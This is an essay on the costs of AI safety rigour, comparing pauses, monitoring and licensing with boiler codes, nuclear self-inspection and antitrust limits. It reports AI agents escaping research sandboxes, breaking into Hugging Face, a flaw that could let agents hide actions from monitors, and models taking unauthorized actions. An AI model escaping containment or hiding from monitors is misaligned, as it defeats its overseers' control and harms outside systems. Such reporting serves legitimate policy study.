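Suppose the engineer with the unsafe weekend test earns $1 million a year, and a major accident would cut her pay by a fifth for five years, costing her $1 million. Refusing to start the test lowers the probability of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points, but carries a 2% chance that she loses her job and $2 million in unvested shares. These figures are invented, but they favour the career argument because they assume that the accident would hurt the whole industry and that she could not avoid the loss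 by changing employers.

Her refusal then saves her 0.001 × $1 million = $1,000 in expected pay and costs her 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000. For her to break even, the refusal would have to lower the probability of an accident by four percentage points. If she also already owns $5 million in shares, and an accident would wipe out 40% of their value, the saving rises to $3,000, which is still far less than $40,000.

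The result is different for her profession as a whole. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes Wang's estimate that the 1,386 people who signed a petition to slow AI development made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. That implies a total staff of roughly 15,000. If each would lose as much pay as the engineer, her refusal saves them $15 million in total. It is in their interest to protect her, and a petition is one way to do so, since a company would find it hard to dismiss 1,386 people at once.

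On self-interest alone, then, the career argument should not persuade a well-paid engineer who has scarce skills and can easily change jobs to refuse to go ahead if refusing puts her job at serious risk. It can justify less risky steps, such as putting her doubts in writing or asking for a second barrier. A company could also make refusing safer. If it cut the chance of dismissal from 2% to 0.05%, refusing would be in her interest even without counting the shares she owns. A rule that lets anyone stop a test without punishment would influence her decision more than a warning about the industry's future, and so might a professional licence that she could lose by going ahead.

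The career argument is stronger for people who would struggle to change jobs, such as data-centre technicians in a small town or support staff without savings. They have more reason than the engineer to want the sandbox closed, but nobody asks them whether the test should run.

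## What rigour costs in money, time and market position

A rule that lets anyone stop a test would protect the engineer, but each stopped test would delay her company. The cost of discipline, C in the opening calculation, includes both money and delay, and a delayed company may also lose business to faster ones. Money is the easiest part to measure, because engineers have built software to very high standards for decades and some teams have published what it cost.

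### Software built to very high standards

The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software is the best-known example of expensive rigour. In *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), Charles Fishman describes 260 people maintaining a 420,000-line program on $35 million a year, or about $83 per line. The last eleven versions contained 17 errors in total, whereas Fishman put the figure for a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000. Much of the effort went into writing down what the software should do before anyone changed it. One change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, affected 6,366 lines and needed 2,500 pages of specification.

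Mathematical proof takes more work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do, did what their specification required. The kernel took 2.2 staff-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, including about nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof found another 144.

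Airliner software has to meet a standard such as DO-178C. Where a failure could bring down the aircraft, the standard sets 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone independent of the author must do the checking. Avionics consultants give very different estimates of the extra cost, from about a quarter more than ordinary software to more than twice as much. (They also sell help with certification.)

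A company can't use these figures to estimate the cost of making a trained model equally reliable. The methods check instructions, but a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with five conditions has 32 possible combinations, but six tests may be enough. The program that runs a model contains few such decisions and follows the same instructions for nearly every question, so a tester could cover most of the program with one question and learn almost nothing about how the model answers others.

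The Shuttle's engineers could also concentrate on the lines they had changed and whatever depended on them, while another round of training may alter every weight in a model. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can yet write one for a general-purpose model, however many staff-years they put in.

The figures are more useful for the software around the model. If the company wrote and proved a 10,000-line sandbox filter at the same rate as the kernel, the work would take about 26 staff-years. At $1 million per staff-year, it would cost $26 million, or roughly 0.05% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026.

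But the filter would run alongside a lot of software that other people wrote. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The flaw could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. A company that wanted Shuttle standards throughout would have to check millions of lines of such software, which is much more expensive than isolating it.

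### What the pauses cost

AI companies have so far lost mainly time to rigour. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the earlier and usually larger stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

| Company | What it held back (2026) | For how long |
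|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos, then its most capable model | February to June |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
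| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI ended its September halt on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it restarted. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched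 all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI has not given a figure for these costs. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that securing its research environments "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs continued in August, so the pauses did not idle all of the company's computers.

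Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra caused a different kind of loss, because an unreleased product earns nothing. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI had a new version of Astra on sale by 17 November, so the delay to an improved flagship was at most about seven weeks.

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is $150 million, or about 0.2% of the company's annualised revenue in October. The company probably loses more by giving up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built. Anthropic's own suspensions were temporary, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the work had resumed under new safeguards by September.

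The pretraining delay may cost much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A rough calculation gives some idea of the money. Anthropic's revenue was growing by about 7.6% a month. If all that growth came from new models, and every future model arrived six weeks late, its revenue at any moment would be

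1 − 1/1.076^1.4 ≈ 0.10,

or about 10% lower than it would have been. At October's rate that is $8 billion a year. The true figure is probably smaller, because existing models also win new customers and the company may catch up. It could be larger if customers move to a rival while they wait.

Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that a large index provider added the shares to its indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so part of the news was already public.

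Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company also kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Tech Trenches still believes that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

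### Safeguards that run all the time

Unlike a pause, monitoring is a continuing expense, because it uses computing power for as long as the models run. In OpenAI's new system, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI systems that investigate it. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and monitors 30% of it, the monitoring costs $600 million a year, far more than the filter or the engineers.

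The cost of safeguards can fall quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters that check a model's conversations for help with weapons and similar dangers, and found that they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reported a design that used one-fortieth of the computing power of the design it was compared with and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. Both papers come from Anthropic, and neither deals with agents escaping from a sandbox. Still, they suggest that a company should not assume safeguards will always cost as much as its first one did.

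### Does rigour save money by preventing rework?

Some engineers think rigour costs nothing in the end because preventing mistakes is cheaper than repairing them. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), wrote that repairing a fault after delivery often costs 100 times as much as repairing it while the team is still writing requirements, though for small, non-critical systems the ratio is closer to five. A mistaken requirement takes an hour to correct on paper, but after delivery the team must also change the design, the code, the tests and the customers' copies.

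The evidence that faults generally take more effort to repair later is weak. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2017) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed for later repairs. However, these teams all followed a disciplined method, which may have made late repairs easier. Modern tools also make changes easier than they were when Boehm first collected his data in the 1970s.

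Studies of software delivery give some support to the claim that rigour pays for itself. The *2016 State of DevOps Report*, based on a large survey, found that the best-performing teams, which tested automatically and made small changes, released software far more often than the others and spent 22% less time on unplanned work and rework. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that approval of changes by an outside manager or committee was associated with slower delivery and had no relation to how often changes failed. These are correlations in self-reported data, so good teams may simply do everything better, but they give reason not to count every extra approval step as rigour.

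The most favourable case is the software for Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft, which Peter Amey describes in *Correctness by Construction* (2002). Engineers wrote the software in a restricted language that let tools detect many faults before testing. Lockheed reported that the most demanding tests cost less than a fifth of the industry norm because so few errors remained. Amey's company sold the language, and its customers may have published their successes more readily than their failures.

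*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documenting safety work can make developers safer and reduce their costs, since a company that can prove it took care faces less liability and may get insurance more easily. The paper cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, and says that aviation's documentation rules have helped innovation by reducing legal uncertainty. Nobody has yet shown how large such savings are for an AI company.

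That summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models with certain tools in its research systems, then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could restart. The escape tests and repairs in September took less than two weeks, and the company could have tried something similar in the spring. Doing the work earlier would have avoided only the disruption and any extra expense from hurrying, because much of the new isolation would have cost money whenever OpenAI built it.

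Suppose early work costs U, and waiting has a probability p of leading to an incident whose extra disruption costs R. Preventing rework pays for the early work only if p × R > U. If U is $100 million and R is $500 million, the probability of an incident must be more than 20%. It may well have been that high for OpenAI's tests in June. A disaster with a one in a thousand chance falls below that threshold, so precautions against it have to be justified by the harm they prevent.

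### Slowing down alone

Scott Alexander thinks a company that stops developing AI on its own gives up a great deal for very little. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, even if none of its staff or computers went to competitors. He thinks it more likely that its researchers would join competitors, its investors would withdraw, and its cloud providers would find other customers. The leading project might then have more talent and computing power. The careful company would lose the influence it needed to argue for better rules, and its collapse would discourage others from doing the same.

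If one company stops, the total effort might fall only slightly. Suppose there are five equal companies, and one run by careful people stops. If four-fifths of its staff and computers go to the other four, the total effort falls by only 4%, and careful people no longer control a fifth of it.

The same reasoning applies between countries if all the American companies stop and China does not. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight rivals at just over four months. Open-weight models have published weights, so anyone can run or modify them, and many come from Chinese developers. If those rivals kept up their pace, three delays of six weeks would use up the whole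 four-month lead. But they may learn from each American release, in which case the delays would slow them somewhat too.

Alexander's argument against stopping is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months. Investors did not abandon the company when it listed its shares, though nobody knows how much more it would have earned by releasing Mythos in February.

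A careful company may even attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic must stay near the frontier for its example to influence other companies, and so speeds up the race it hopes to improve.

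### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), makes the easier proposal that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable might do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

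Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that others can check its promises. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, their governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. The second may need the government's help, since competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead.

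Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed within days. Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026) describes him on stage in Los Angeles, agreeing with President Trump, who was on speakerphone, that they would not let a slowdown happen. He thought it was wrong to present speed and safety as alternatives. In an interview quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, he said he wanted America to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but added that Nvidia would never ship a product that was unsafe or not ready.

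Huang is right that good engineering sometimes makes a team faster, as the C-130J suggests. But his safeguard would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for sale. His position also shifted. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that a few weeks earlier he had told developers to pace themselves if they felt out of control. Infobae points out that he also has a commercial interest, since each month's delay in training delays orders for Nvidia's chips.

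Investors seem to have expected a joint slowdown to be expensive, at least for suppliers. Several large AI stocks fell by 4–8% after Amodei's essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). The investor Gene Munster thought the fall was excessive. He compared the likely slowdown to going from 200 miles an hour to 195, because each company would still gain by going faster than the rest. Other companies' spending on safety is revenue for security firms such as CrowdStrike, whose shares rose by nearly 14% in a day.

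### Users who wait and developers who cannot pay

Delay also harms the people who would have used the product. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If a new model led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, releasing the model six weeks late would lead to about 11,500 more deaths. That figure assumes that nothing else was holding up the treatment. Clinical trials and manufacturing take years, so a delay in training may not change when patients get it. Most users would be affected less, for example by having to use a less capable coding assistant for six more weeks.

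The same length of delay may set an AI company back further as AI progress speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay postpones as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. But the same progress also increases the danger, so the time may be more valuable to people working on safeguards too.

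Critics also accuse the large developers of wanting costly standards because smaller companies can't meet them. If an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $50 million, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. The newsletter AI Central argues that the burden falls hardest on open-weight developers, which it says have no central organisation for evaluators to join. This is true of some volunteer projects, but many open-weight models come from large companies. The greater difficulty for open-weight developers is that nobody can monitor or recall a model after release, once strangers have copied it.

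AI Central also complains that the remedies companies proposed in September do not address sandbox design, where OpenAI failed. The pilot review by METR and Redwood is evidence against this complaint, since outsiders with enough access did find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

The suspicion about motives is harder to settle. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, expects compliance costs to give open-source AI an advantage, the opposite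 of what AI Central fears. Arora and AI Central could both be right if the rules burden small American firms but do not reach developers abroad.

Lawmakers can limit the burden on small developers by applying expensive duties only to the most capable models. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, which exempts most small developers. A threshold like this does little for a new company that wants to build models that advanced, but such a company already needs billions of dollars for computing.

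### Which costs remain if every company acts

Some of these costs exist only because a company acts alone. Others remain or grow when everyone takes the same precautions.

| Cost | One company acts | All frontier developers act |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, isolation and monitoring | The company pays | Remains, though companies can share methods |
| Users' wait for better models | Short, because users can turn to a rival | Remains, and may be longer |
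| Lead, customers and staff lost to other frontier developers | Possibly large | Mostly disappears |
| Ground lost to developers outside the agreement | Possibly large | Remains until they join |
| Checking that everyone complies | Optional | New cost |
| Barriers to small developers | None | New cost if the rules apply to them |

Mowshowitz says developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because doing so while protecting trade secrets turned out to be "expensive and annoying".

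Suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $200 million in wages and computing and $3 billion in business lost to its rivals. If its rivals delay too, each developer still pays the $200 million but keeps most of the $3 billion. A company may therefore be honest when it says that it can't afford a long delay alone but would accept one that applied to all developers. It can't give the same reason for leaving a forgotten connection open in a sandbox, because closing it takes little time.

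## Professional norms and who could enforce them

Closing a forgotten connection takes little effort, but it may not happen if the person who wants it closed has no power to insist. Similarly, engineers knew a good deal about building safe steam boilers decades before anyone could make factory owners use that knowledge.

### How boilers got a code

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to the insurer's records quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Owners were running larger boilers at higher pressures to get more work out of them. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the usual rating for an engine at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880.)

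The danger is easy to calculate. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / thickness.

Suppose a boiler has a radius of 30 inches, its plate tears at 55,000 psi, and a rule limits the stress to less than a fifth of that. The wall must be at least 0.08 inches thick at 30 psi and 0.22 inches at 80 psi. If an owner raises the pressure to 80 psi in a boiler that only just met the rule at 30 psi, its safety factor falls from 5 to under 2, and rust or bad riveting may remove the remaining margin. An inspector can check such a rule with a measuring tool and a pressure gauge.

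*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compares early builders of steam engines with people who put software in charge of dangerous machinery. Engines became more powerful faster than anyone learned why boilers burst, and some early safety devices failed because their inventors had misunderstood the cause. The comparison fits frontier AI at least as well as it fitted the software of 1994.

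Private organisations acted before most governments did. Congress regulated steamboats from 1838, but no state had a legal code for boilers on land in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people. Design World credits the company's inspectors with setting high standards for construction, but they could apply those standards only to owners who wanted the company's insurance.

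That changed after 10 March 1905, when an old backup boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. ASME's *Engineering History* describes how the state then appointed a five-man board to write a boiler law. Other states wrote different rules, which gave manufacturers a reason to want a single code. ASME's volunteers started writing one in 1911, and ASME published it in 1915 as a 114-page book. States and cities gradually made it law.

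Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although better boiler designs also contributed. Engineers wrote the code, but it was enforceable because states could forbid a boiler and insurers could refuse to cover one. Reaching that point took 35 years from ASME's founding.

### A licence for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to give AI engineers a similar force. She outlined the idea in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Anyone who builds commercial AI would need a licence, as doctors do. University courses would have to cover safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now require. A federal board would examine applicants and, with the professional associations, set technical and ethical standards. Engineers who broke these standards could face fines, suspension or the loss of their licence.

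Courts could also enforce professional norms through malpractice suits. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, but in a malpractice case it relies on expert testimony to decide whether the professional followed the profession's accepted practice. A surgeon who did so isn't liable merely because a broken leg heals badly. American courts have refused to apply this standard to programmers, partly because they have no licence and no enforceable professional code.

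Sharma gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers built in the first months of COVID-19 to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare. One review examined 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use, because their makers had made basic errors in training or testing them. Hospitals were already using some of the tools. Sharma's proposal would treat such training and testing errors as malpractice.

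The argument from medicine is mainly that licensing gives professionals the power to resist their employers. A hospital may want to cut its budget, but it cannot order a doctor to treat patients below the accepted standard, because both would be liable. Sharma thinks a licence would likewise give an engineer "the trump card on development decisions". The employer would probably pay for the engineer's malpractice insurance, so it would have its own reason to prevent claims against her.

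In structural engineering, a licensing board can punish carelessness. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a joint, and the engineers had approved the drawings without checking that joint. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible. Other engineers could learn from the case what they take responsibility for when they sign drawings.

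However, licensing covers less of engineering than Sharma suggests when she says every other branch uses this system. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, and only about a fifth of American engineers have a licence. Most aircraft designers don't have one. Aviation relies on a government agency to certify the aircraft, so it achieved its safety record without giving each engineer a veto.

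Sharma concedes that medical boards are short of staff and money and tolerate poor care, and that licensed professions have used their boards to keep competitors out. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She would therefore give at least half the seats on an AI engineering board to people who do not practise AI engineering, and might give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

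Her proposal also has a gap that affects the engineer with the unsafe test. Sharma would exempt research, because a doctor who studies a treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine, and she leaves the board to decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. OpenAI's July test was research on a prototype that the company never meant to sell, so a licence that covered only products would not have applied to it. The exemption makes sense for a chemistry experiment that is contained in a laboratory, but an AI agent can reach systems outside the laboratory while it is being tested.

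It is also unclear what the board would enforce. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered treating ordinary software developers as professionals, doubts that the idea suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma replies that licensing would push the field to agree, and that a profession can begin by forbidding the worst practices. Her model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. Language models can change a lot in that time. Six years before the Hugging Face break-in, the best ones could write a passable paragraph. A board could probably agree on rules for sandboxes within a year, but a manual on how to train a model might be obsolete by the time it was finished.

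### The computing profession's earlier attempt

Programmers have had this argument before. In the 1990s the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main American computing societies, worked together to make software engineering a profession. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The ACM then asked a panel of experts, including Leveson, whether licences would make safety-critical software safer.

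The panel thought they would not, because there was no agreed body of knowledge that programmers could master to ensure they built safe software. A licence might therefore reassure the public without protecting it. Candidates would also have to pass the general engineering exam, which covered subjects such as thermodynamics that most programmers never study or need. The ACM came out against licensing in 1999 and withdrew from the joint work in 2000, but the IEEE Computer Society continued. David Parnas, a pioneer of software design who took the Society's side, argued that useful knowledge did exist and that many working programmers lacked it.

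Supporters of licensing software engineers got their exam in 2013. Over six years, 81 people took it, and the national council of licensing boards discontinued it after April 2019. This is good evidence that programmers saw no use for a voluntary licence, but we can infer little from it about a compulsory one, because almost no software job required the qualification.

An oath would be easier to introduce. Canadian engineers have taken one since 1925, in a ceremony at which they receive an iron ring. In 2018 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed a version of the Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. That same year McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code changes what people decide, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each with an ethical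 choice at work. Some participants saw the ACM's code first, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not seen it.

The experiment tested how a few minutes' reading affected imaginary decisions, so it doesn't show what years of training or a public ceremony might do. The code in the study also carried no penalty for breaking it. The result fits the history of boilers, where written standards had little effect on owners who were free to ignore them.

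### An industry that inspects itself

Companies could also enforce norms on one another. The best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and Victor and Bhardwaj use the image in that title.

Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and interviewing them. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It reveals the grades only at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business their plant is putting at risk.

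Shame was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the nuclear regulator, the NRC, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO's president then bluntly told the owner's board that its managers had failed, and the company's two top executives left within months. In Rees's account, INPO's criticism carried weight because every executive knew that the NRC could shut down his plant too.

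Operators also have financial reasons to meet INPO's standards. Their mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. Federal law makes each operator liable for part of the damage from the others' accidents. If one accident exhausts the ordinary insurance, every operator can owe up to about $160 million per reactor. Nuclear executives therefore know some of what another operator's accident could cost them.

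American plants improved under this arrangement. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining.

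The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, partly in response to Bhopal, and required all members to sign up to principles and codes of practice. At first no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association expelled nobody for failing to. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions at more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members' plants did not cut emissions faster than other companies' plants, and by some measures they were slower.

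*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. If both studies are right, the most likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies will share and use advice that protects their own property, but they need more pressure to pay for protecting others. AI companies would need that pressure to guard against an agent escaping from a sandbox, because the escape would mostly harm others.

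Frontier developers have had a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. They use it to share information about vulnerabilities and publish recommendations, but it does not inspect or grade its members. Turning it into something like INPO would be harder than creating INPO was for the nuclear utilities, which had local monopolies in 1979 and lost no customers by explaining their methods to one another. An inspector from a rival AI company might learn commercially valuable methods as well as how to isolate a network. Independent inspectors would avoid that problem, and an insurer could still use their grades.

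### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and an industry could not overrule it on grounds of safety.

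The boiler code led to a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Employees of a rival manufacturer who sat on the relevant ASME committee helped obtain a letter implying that the device did not meet the code. The rival's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done.

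Competitors may still work together in many ways, for example by telling one another about security flaws, writing voluntary standards through an open process, or paying an independent body to inspect them. The legal risk grows as an agreement comes closer to limiting what they sell. If frontier developers all agreed to delay their next models by six weeks, a court might treat that as competitors restricting output. An agreement not to start any agent test until outsiders have tried and failed to break out of the sandbox should be much easier to defend, because it restricts output very little and has an obvious safety purpose.

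Official encouragement does not guarantee that an agreement between companies is legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse an agreement to raise prices by showing that government officials had tacitly approved it. The White House accord on AI may not protect its signatories either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings are probably legally safe while they concern sandboxes and monitors. Before using them to agree on a slowdown, the companies would be wise to get an exemption from Congress or at least a written opinion from the Justice Department.

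### California's law and the White House accord

A government can make a norm binding without the industry's agreement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The act also protects some employees who report dangers.

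The law sets no minimum standard for sandboxes and does not require an outside audit. A developer must follow its own plan, but that plan can promise little. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in under these rules.

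The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for more, including outside audits, but none of it is enforceable. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as one page long.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also due to announce by then how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that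 date. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against. That order would be odd in accounting, though it may be better than waiting.

### Evaluators inside the company

The first step in Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, giving outside evaluators an employee's access, has gone further than the accord. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary outside testing is not enough. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. The agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught them. Evaluators who see only the model also cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover all its uses, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but this interest does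 not weaken its argument.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators are starting on more limited terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

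These terms are better than those METR's staff and Redwood had when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI excluded its safeguards from that investigation. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

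OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are well chosen but the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

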